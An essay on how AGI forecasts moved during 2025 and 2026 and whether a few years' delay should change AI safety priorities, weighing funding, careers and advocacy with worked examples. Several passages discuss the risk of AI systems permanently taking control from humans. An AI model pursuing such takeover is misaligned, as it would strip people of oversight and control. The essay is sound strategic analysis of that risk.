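# Whether AGI arriving a few years later than expected should change AI safety strategy

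## How AGI forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who work on AI safety (roughly, keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe) have spent years trying to predict when one of them will succeed. The date matters to them because research programmes, laws and the training of new researchers take years to have an effect, so some of this work would come too late if AGI arrived early. In early 2025, many of them planned around a date of about 2027. By the end of that year, many forecasts had moved to the early 2030s. During 2026, several moved part of the way back towards their earlier dates, and one prominent group returned to 2027.

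In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone. A full forecast spreads probability over many dates, but people usually quote a single number, commonly the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, and the mode is the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. AGI forecasts tend to be lopsided in this way because the possible dates start at the present and extend far into the future.

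The milestones also need separating. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the word AGI and uses narrower terms:

- An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather lose its human researchers too. This amounts to fully automated AI research, meaning that AI does all the research and development that produces better AI.
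- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group gives a date for AGI, this is what it means.

Many forecasters expect AI's abilities to grow rapidly as AI improves AI, which they call an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is a broader term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, whether it takes months or many years.

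### Early 2025

The short forecasts of early 2025 followed OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Rob Wiblin, podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, reviewed the period (80,000 Hours, 2026). He recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI equivalent to a data centre full of geniuses was quite likely within two or three years.

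In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion. It was widely read, and many readers took its title for a prediction. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, explained at the time that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

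### The longer forecasts of late 2025

Over the following months, nearly everyone's forecasts also moved later. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the date for the first general AI system slipped by a little over two years, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, according to 80,000 Hours.

Wiblin traced the change to several disappointments. Companies had trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. People had hoped the skill would spread to messier work, but mostly it didn't. The models got much better at proofs and programs but still couldn't organise an event. More than two thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models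 think for longer, which costs money at every use, and companies didn't have enough chips to scale this up by the same factor again. Models also still lacked continual learning, the ability to learn on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin doubted how far this reasoning held, because each time companies had run into diminishing returns on one method, they had found something else to scale.

The most widely reported revision came instead from a new forecasting model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human professional's work, that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The model extends that trend, uses a guess at the horizon an automated coder would need, and adjusts for slowing growth in compute (the computing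 power used to train and run AI) and for AI's contribution to its own development. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, it forecast a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, in December 2031. A version of the model behind *AI 2027* had forecast January 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes about two of those five years to a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The older model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and also contained a bug. Revised parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and counting the compute used by experiments each account for roughly one year. Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounts for only about seven months. Most of the revision therefore came from corrections to the model rather than evidence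 that AI was slowing down.

Press coverage then added to the confusion. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected to similar coverage in the Guardian and other newspapers because reporters had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with a new model output, and the output on the project's website used Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's.

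Forecasters' personal estimates differ from their models' outputs. Lifland put the automated coder about a year and a half later than his model did, to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the modelled takeoff was too slow. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's personal median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. These shifts of about two and a half and three and a half years are large enough to matter, but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

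### The reversal of 2026

Wiblin's explanation of why forecasts had lengthened was out of date almost as soon as he published it. Over the winter, programmers had discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, running in a coding tool called Claude Code, could finish substantial projects on its own. In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models on the same day.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved earlier by about as much. One reason was that they now thought the time horizon measured by METR was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had previously assumed. Another reason, which relied more on judgement, was that Kokotajlo lowered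 his requirement for an automated coder after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, from handling three-year tasks with 80% reliability to handling one-year tasks.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said that by July he had shortened his forecast by about a year, which he thought typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he called 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May. He also dropped much of his earlier worry about the cost of thinking time, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI completed METR's tasks for around 3% of what a human would cost and that this share did not rise for longer tasks.

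Wiblin's review is useful mainly for its reasons to doubt that progress will be fast. METR's tasks are cleanly specified software problems, the work AI is best at, and the human professionals who set the comparison times had never seen the code before. Coding is also only part of AI research. AI systems that ran a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco kept them open but lost money on both. Wiblin therefore still saw a real chance of slow progress into the mid-2030s, especially if skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over well to messy ones, or if automated research stalls for lack of compute, whose growth may slow around 2030.

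In August the AI Futures Project added a second way of dating the automated coder, simple enough to work by hand. Let *U* be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that *U* − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady interval *d*. The wait is then

$$t = d \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{coder}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings, which takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028. This result is sensitive to inputs that are poorly known. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a current uplift of 4, while METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study but considered those figures too low. Lifland, Kokotajlo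 and Halstead (2026) weighed this method with others in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their medians for the automated coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
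|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Personal medians, from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and colleagues and Lifland and colleagues. A dash marks a milestone for which no comparable figure appears here.*

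### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest single jump came in November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and on 5 November METR published their estimate that AI capabilities there were advancing at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

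In July, Wiblin noted that Anthropic's own capability index had jumped with a large model called Mythos and then seemed to return to its old slope. He took this as a tentative sign that progress had not permanently sped up, but warned that two data points could not settle the question. According to Mowshowitz, this reading holds only for public models, and the slope is steeper when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

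Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

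The forecast moved this far because of one report that outsiders can't properly check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that METR relies on the company's cooperation for access.

The inference also has a gap. Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with his position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, he points out that the findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which faster AI research does not supply. This seems right, and it leaves the forecast for a superhuman researcher better supported than the one for AGI. But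 the forecast for a superhuman researcher is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that this difference grew from June to October. He used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the same detail, so the two sides are partly relying on data from different companies.

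Mowshowitz thought the situation was dire before METR's report, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### The long end, and the record so far

Many informed people never expected AGI around 2027. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to take over all human occupations. The two milestones sound too similar to be nearly seventy years apart, and the AI Futures Project suspects that most experts have not thought much about the question. In July 2026, Wiblin noted that some people in the AI industry still thought superintelligence was 15, 20 or even 25 years away. The Metaculus forecast from the start of 2026, November 2033, fell between these longer forecasts and 2027.

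Forecasters' recent record helps show how much weight the long forecasts should get. In October, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on past questions) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the figure was $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate, with events running at 70–90%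 of its pace.

This is a reason not to take the long forecasts at face value, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date. The questions Todd could score were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been fastest, and he agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Someone who underestimated how quickly mathematics scores would rise could still be right that the final progress to AGI will take a long time.

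### Urgency and ranking

A forecaster's median can move by two or three years in either direction within twelve months, and at any given time serious forecasters disagree by a decade or more. Anyone who wants AI to go well has to act in the meantime. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

A new forecast date for AGI can change a person's behaviour without changing their strategy. Suppose a funder has ranked ten grant proposals and then learns that AGI will probably come three years sooner than expected. If all ten now look more pressing but the same proposal still ranks first, the funder may pay out grants faster, but only the urgency has changed. The strategy changes when the new date helps or hurts some proposals more than others, enough to put a different one at the top.

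A change in timelines can make someone's existing advice more urgent, or it can change how they rank the options. The AI Futures Project had already published proposals for pacing AI development by August. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues gave much the same advice more forcefully, calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace the frontier. Wiblin's ranking of the options changed. He declined to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause in 2023, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the downsides, partly because of shorter timelines. Whether a few years' difference in the arrival of AGI should change strategy depends on whether the best actions under the earlier date differ from the best actions under the later one.

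## The case that the priorities stay the same

When forecasts lengthened during 2025, several well-known people in AI safety thought their advice should stay as it was. Put together, their reasons form an argument in three steps:

1. Preparing the world for AGI takes longer than either the early forecasts or the lengthened ones allow.
2. The same few large tasks are unfinished on both.
3. The same actions therefore come first on both.

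Wiblin made a version of this case at the end of his January 2026 review for 80,000 Hours, under the heading "Even long timelines are short". He noted that longtime sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who used to think AI able to replace a human worker was decades away if it came at all, now put it about ten years away. Wiblin thought two years was "clearly nowhere near enough time" to prepare for the social, political, economic and military upheaval, and that ten years "isn't comfortable either".

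He took the point about the sceptics from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, whose essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) was published in the same month as *AI 2027*. Toner describes a debate from before ChatGPT, when people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, international consensus about which systems are too dangerous to build or deploy, and security to stop adversaries from stealing AI companies' systems, because all this could take years or decades. People with "long" timelines replied that nothing pointed to such AI within, say, 30 years, and that bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions deserved the attention instead.

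Toner considers that a sensible disagreement for its time, but most forecasts now fall inside the window that used to count as short. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord cites Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work as an example of a long forecast today. Anyone who used to agree that AI within 20 years would justify starting now has little reason to wait.

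Under a repost of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that timelines have shortened only in the tech circles Toner knows. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed. The objection fairly describes who has changed their mind, and the physicists may know something about their own work that AI researchers don't. But it concerns whether AGI will come within 20 years, which anyone choosing between 2027 and the early 2030s has already accepted.

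### What a delay of a few years does not justify

The argument became more common in late 2025 because some officials had drawn the opposite conclusion. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now disproved. For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether they had changed their minds.

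Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly, but none of the views Lovely reports had softened as a result. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, "We should have a lot of people working on this." A month later, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, made a similar argument in the post explaining its longer forecasts. It still believed, as it had in April 2025, that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built and might be built soon, and that people should therefore prepare for them to come soon.

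This argument works as an answer to Sacks and Krishnan. A danger that justified preparation when it was two years away still justifies it at seven. But Toner's figure of 30 years exposes a weakness. With 30 years, a funder could train a generation of researchers before needing their results, but with two years that would waste money. An argument that applies equally to two, ten and 30 years can justify working on the problem, but it can't establish what to do first. To show that priorities stay the same, its proponents need a narrower claim, that the order of tasks is the same for any timeline between about two and seven years.

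### Whether partial preparation helps

Much of the preparation for AGI is useful even when incomplete, which also weakens the argument that there isn't enough time on either forecast. Better security at an AI company would stop some thieves even if it couldn't stop a determined government, and a ministry with ten officials who understand AI will handle an emergency better than a ministry with none. If full preparation takes 20 years, having five years instead of two could still remove a lot of risk.

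The people who make the argument seem to accept that a few more years would help. Wiblin calls two years hopeless and ten merely uncomfortable, and the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Lovely, "Thank God we have more time".

Accepting it doesn't refute their conclusion, though. If the extra years helped every project equally, the same project would still rank first, as with the funder's ten proposals.

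Those who think the priorities stay the same also argue that a later date may bring no more preparation than an early one, because governments relax when the forecast lengthens. Ladish was relieved, but there was also a good deal of frustration among the people Lovely interviewed. Kokotajlo said "AI policy seems to be getting worse". Others worried that the European Union's AI Act, California's safety law SB 53 and the new interest of some members of Congress in AGI were vulnerable, because Washington was treating a short-term disappointment as proof that the danger had passed. If so, the first job on either timeline is to persuade governments to start preparing.

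This is a good reply about governments but a weaker one about researchers, who don't stop work when a White House adviser loses interest. A three-year delay gives them roughly three more years of research, so how much the delay matters depends on what that research achieves.

### When takeover looks like the default

Some people think a delay of a few years would achieve very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want them to have. MIRI (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development.

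Some people would keep the same priorities because they think takeover risk (the chance that AI systems permanently take control from humans) is very high on any plausible AGI arrival date. They expect that five more years of alignment work at the present pace wouldn't solve the problem, and that only stopping the race would help much. In August 2025, when most forecasts of AGI's arrival were moving later, Nate Soares of MIRI told the Atlantic that "we've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*).

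MIRI's record fits this reasoning. In 2023, one of its main objectives became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human knowledge had advanced enough, with no set number of years. In June 2026, after forecasts had moved later and then partly back, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) still described the organisation as working to inform policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt. The view also doesn't depend on a forecast. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky decline to guess, saying that it may take another ten years or the breakthrough may come tomorrow. They point out that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July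 of that year.

Pessimism makes the arrival date matter less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pessimist thinks takeover would be 95% likely if superintelligence arrived today, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by one percentage point. A less worried person starts at 40% and thinks each year lowers the risk by two points. Each can support either a campaign with a one-in-ten chance of winning a permanent halt, which would remove the remaining risk, or a programme that doubles the yearly progress of alignment research.

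| | Arrival in one year | Arrival in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: risk at arrival | 94% | 89% |
| Pessimist: reduction from the campaign | 9.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Pessimist: reduction from doubled research | 1 point | 6 points |
| Less worried: risk at arrival | 38% | 28% |
| Less worried: reduction from the campaign | 3.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Less worried: reduction from doubled research | 2 points | 12 points |

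*An illustration with invented figures. Reductions are in percentage points of takeover risk.*

The pessimist should back the campaign whether AGI is one year away or six, while the less worried person should back the campaign if it is one year away and research if it is six. MIRI's conclusion therefore follows from its premises, but other people can reach it only if they share both the high estimate of the starting risk and the low opinion of what research achieves in a year. The example also assumes that the campaign is equally likely to succeed on both dates, which is doubtful. Ord expects an agreement between the United States and China to become easier as AI systems become more visibly dangerous.

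Even within MIRI, views differ. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written in April 2025, the MIRI researcher Max Harms says that paths through superintelligence currently look doomed. Yet he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030 than about superintelligence that arrives earlier, and he recalls Kokotajlo saying the same. If humanity somehow reaches 2050 without handing the planet to AI or suffering some other huge disaster, Harms thinks it will probably be safe. He also thinks that a pause might once have left alignment researchers studying the wrong things with no way to find out, but that they can now do useful work on existing models.

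If Harms is right, a few years matter a good deal even to a pessimist. His first priority is still to slow AI down, as MIRI's is, but a slower future changes his lower priorities. People who have paused AI can't count on it to solve the world's other problems, so he wants some planning to go into geopolitical stability, climate change and general prosperity.

### Broad goals and particular projects

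It is hard to dispute that the big tasks remain unfinished. In July 2026 Wiblin drew attention to a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for managing the speed of AI development. Those tools would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2035. Another such task is checking that each side keeps to an agreement. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded the same month, Ord complained that many people who call such checks impossible have thought about them for less than eight hours.

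People whose forecasts differ by ten years or so also want similar things. Ord's median for transformative AI, by which he means AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, is 2038. He nevertheless favours a moratorium on superintelligence and wants preparation to begin now. Kokotajlo expects the decisive years much sooner and wants development slowed, while MIRI gives no date and wants it halted. This is only weak evidence for the argument, because all three also think the risk is far too high to accept, which alone might explain why they agree.

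Alignment research and international agreement can remain top priorities under both forecasts, even if the best projects for pursuing them change. Alignment research includes safety tests that a company can run on its next model, as well as the search for an alternative to current methods, which might take a decade. An international agreement could set up a hotline between two governments or be a treaty with inspectors.

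When one project would do ten times as much good as another, a few years' change in the AGI forecast should usually not affect which to choose. Ord, defending slow projects, says the chance that AI arrives first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20%, or in a bad case by half, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Suppose a longer forecast cuts the loss from 50% to 20%. The project then keeps 80% of its value instead of 50%, so its expected value is 1.6 times what it was. That can make it better than a quick project of similar quality, but not better than one that was already twice as good.

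This supports the case for stable priorities better than most of the arguments its proponents make. But it applies only to someone whose forecast already covers a wide range of dates. A person who is nearly certain that AGI will come next year gives a five-year project perhaps a 5% chance of finishing in time. If new evidence raises that to 50%, the project becomes ten times as attractive and may well move from the bottom of the list to the top.

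Another reason to be slow to change priorities is that forecasts swing too much. In the February 2026 update to his review for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin judged that the relative calm of October 2025 had probably gone too far, and that the new urgency probably did too. From past experience, he suspected that the change in mood would be larger than the change in what AI could do. A funder who moved all their money into slow projects that October would have felt pressure to move it back within four months, with little to show for either decision. Keeping the same priorities avoids that waste. But some decisions can't wait for the forecasts to settle. Starting a doctorate or founding an institute is a commitment of several years, and whether it is wise depends on how likely AGI is to arrive before the work produces results.

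## The case for shifting towards slower-paying work

An AI safety project that takes years to reduce risk will come too late if AGI arrives first. A later arrival therefore helps slow projects much more than quick ones. Some people in AI safety conclude that when forecasts moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, the ranking of projects should have changed too, with more money and careers going into slower work.

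*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, sets out the basis for this view by comparing worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For the later dates, they see more value in outreach to high-school and university students, in supporting early-career politicians, and in building an AI safety community in China, which would take a long time and matter more if China has caught up by then. For 2027, they see more value in investing in today's leading AI companies and in detailed plans for using existing safety techniques. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney similarly thinks people at AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on a very early arrival, and he puts policy work in middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China)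 among the slower options.

Ord's essay for Forethought adds founding a research field, rising through a large organisation, and writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then wait at least another year.

| Project | What has to happen before it reduces risk |
|---|---|
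| Safety work inside an AI company | The company applies it to its next models |
| A plan built from existing techniques | A company or government adopts it |
| A book | The author writes and publishes it, and readers act on it |
| A doctorate | The student learns to do research and produces useful results |
| Policy work in a middle power | Its government acts, then influences the countries building AGI |
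| Backing a junior politician | The politician rises to an influential office |
| An AI safety community in China | Researchers build a field and gain the ear of companies and officials |
| Outreach to school students | The students finish school, train and find relevant jobs |

*Projects in rough order of payoff time, shortest first. The order is approximate.*

MacAskill and Taylor compare AGI arriving in 2027 with AGI arriving in 2035 or later, a bigger gap than the one by which forecasters pushed back their estimates in 2025. A 16-year-old who first heard about AI safety at the end of that year will be about 22 in 2031, and probably just finishing a degree. The projects at the bottom of the table may need a longer delay than the forecasts imply.

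### A worked example

A simple illustration shows how much difference the date can make. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does arrive, and that a project is worth nothing unless it finishes first. If the median arrival is *m* years away, a project with a payoff time of *t* years finishes in time with probability

$$P = 2^{-t/m}$$

because the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived halves every *m* years.

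| Median arrival | One-year project | Four-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| 6 years away | 89% | 63% | 31% |

*An illustration: the chance that each project finishes before AGI arrives.*

If the median forecast puts AGI six years away instead of two, a one-year project is about 1.3 times as likely to finish in time, a four-year project 2.5 times as likely, and a ten-year project ten times as likely.

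Suppose the two shorter projects cost the same, and the four-year one does twice as much good if it succeeds. With the median two years away, the four-year project has an expected value of 0.50 (twice 25%) and the one-year project 0.71, so a funder should choose the one-year project. With the median six years away, the values are 1.26 and 0.89, so the funder should choose the four-year project. But if the four-year project does five times as much good, it is already the better choice with the median two years away, by 1.25 to 0.71, and the later forecast doesn't change the decision.

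The ranking of these two projects therefore changes only if the slow one is between 1.4 and 2.8 times as good as the quick one. For the ten-year project, the range is 2.8 to about 23. So the case for reranking is strongest for very slow projects with large payoffs, though these will probably still finish too late.

Forecasters' real revisions in 2025 were smaller than the one in the illustration. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from about three years away to about five. On the same assumptions, a four-year project had to be twice as good as a one-year project before the revision and 1.5 times as good after it. Lifland's median went from about six years away to nine, which lowers that ratio only from 1.4 to 1.3. Few funders can estimate a project's value precisely enough for that difference to matter, so someone who shared Lifland's forecast had little reason to rerank one-year and four-year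 projects. A ten-year project did become noticeably more attractive, because it had to be only twice as good as a one-year project, down from 2.8 times.

The result also depends on how widely a forecaster spreads the probability around the median. People with narrow forecasts have the most reason to rerank projects, because a later median can raise a four-year project's chance of finishing in time from almost zero to near certainty. A forecaster with a long tail might spread half the probability evenly over the next two years and half over the following 20. The median is still two years away, but the four-year project has a 45% chance of finishing in time, against 75% for a one-year project. If the four-year project is twice as valuable, it already ranks first, and a later median doesn't change the ranking.

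Ord's range of possible AGI arrival dates is very wide. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that AGI arrives first. He was unsure whether to write his book *The Precipice* because AGI might be too close, and he is now glad he did. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which Ord had not heard of and which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large benefits, but Ord chose them after they had succeeded. A funder looking at ten proposals for new fields can't tell which will grow as AI governance did, and should expect a much smaller benefit on average.

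People reranked their projects when AGI forecasts shortened. When 80,000 Hours turned its attention to AGI, it did less to build the wider effective altruism community (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) and suggested that others consider work that produces results sooner. Anyone who thought that change was right should be willing to reverse some of it when forecasts lengthen by a similar amount.

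### Politics, advocacy and money

In April 2025, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complained that people in AI safety talked about timelines far too much. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that a project is probably too fragile to be worth doing if every new forecast can upset it. She had seen people abandon projects whose returns might peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She thought her own project, an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, was a good idea on almost any timeline.

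The commenter tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median, but listed several decisions that depend on the date. One is political strategy, because the date affects which American administration will make the most important decisions about AI. In the illustration, the chance that AGI arrives within a four-year presidential term is 75% if the median is two years away at the start of the term, and 37% if it is six. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 to calculate a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that. Another commenter, OscarD, concluded that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party should lean towards the Republicans if AGI is likely before January 2029. For later dates, the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency.

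In the same discussion, David Manheim said that if AI threatens 90% unemployment or human extinction, the same policies are needed whether it arrives in five years or seven, even though the politics will differ. For example, a law requiring safety tests might have the same text in either case, but its supporters would need different allies.

The date also affects how much advocates gain by speaking out now. If the crucial decisions are two years away, the officials who make them will probably remember today's warnings, but in eight years many of today's officials will have left. tlevin thinks this matters a great deal when choosing between public communication and slower work such as research or training people. Ord also sees a danger that the public will dismiss those who gave the warnings if years pass without the dramatic effects they described.

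Elmore thinks advocacy builds up instead of fading. When another commenter asked whether calling for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one later, she replied that people need time to get used to the idea, and that a frightening incident will only help if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such things. Both could be right about different kinds of advocacy. A briefing for one official loses most of its value when the official leaves, while a campaign that recruits members can grow every year. If so, a later AGI date favours building movements over briefing officials, much as supporters of slower work would recommend.

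According to tlevin, donors have several reasons to spend later, but these become much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that tens of billions of dollars could do much good in a very short time, because new organisations need years to hire and train people. They also note that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be 1.2 to 1.6 times its present size after two years and 1.8 to 3.8 times after six, so money that helps it grow has far more effect by the later date.

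Waiting to give is also risky for donors who hold shares in AI companies. The Forethought note points out that a later AGI leaves more time for valuations to crash or for other companies to overtake today's leaders. A donor who keeps such shares in order to give more in 2032 is counting on AGI arriving late, but the shares do best if it arrives early.

### Training and careers

For most people, the largest decision of this kind is how long to train. Suppose a graduate can either start useful work now or spend four years training, produce nothing meanwhile, and then do more good each year until AGI arrives. On the worked example's assumptions, training is worthwhile if the graduate then achieves more than 4 times as much per year when the median date for AGI is two years away, or more than 1.6 times as much when it is six years away.

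Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, commented on Elmore's post that investing in career capital (skills, contacts and reputation) or in building organisations or movements can give people about ten times as much leverage. He thought many people should therefore be on paths that build their influence into the 2030s, even though some would be too late. A tenfold gain justifies four years of training whether AGI arrives on the earlier or the later date, but a threefold gain, which is probably more typical, justifies it only if AGI arrives on the later date.

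The assumption that students produce nothing while studying is too pessimistic for a doctorate. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* describes a PhD as closer to an entry-level research job than to several more years of school. Suppose a four-year doctorate delivers a quarter of its value at the end of each year. On average, 45% of the value arrives before AGI if the median is two years away, and 76% if it is six. If all the value came at the end, the figures would be 25% and 63%. The date of AGI still matters, but less than it would if students produced nothing before graduating.

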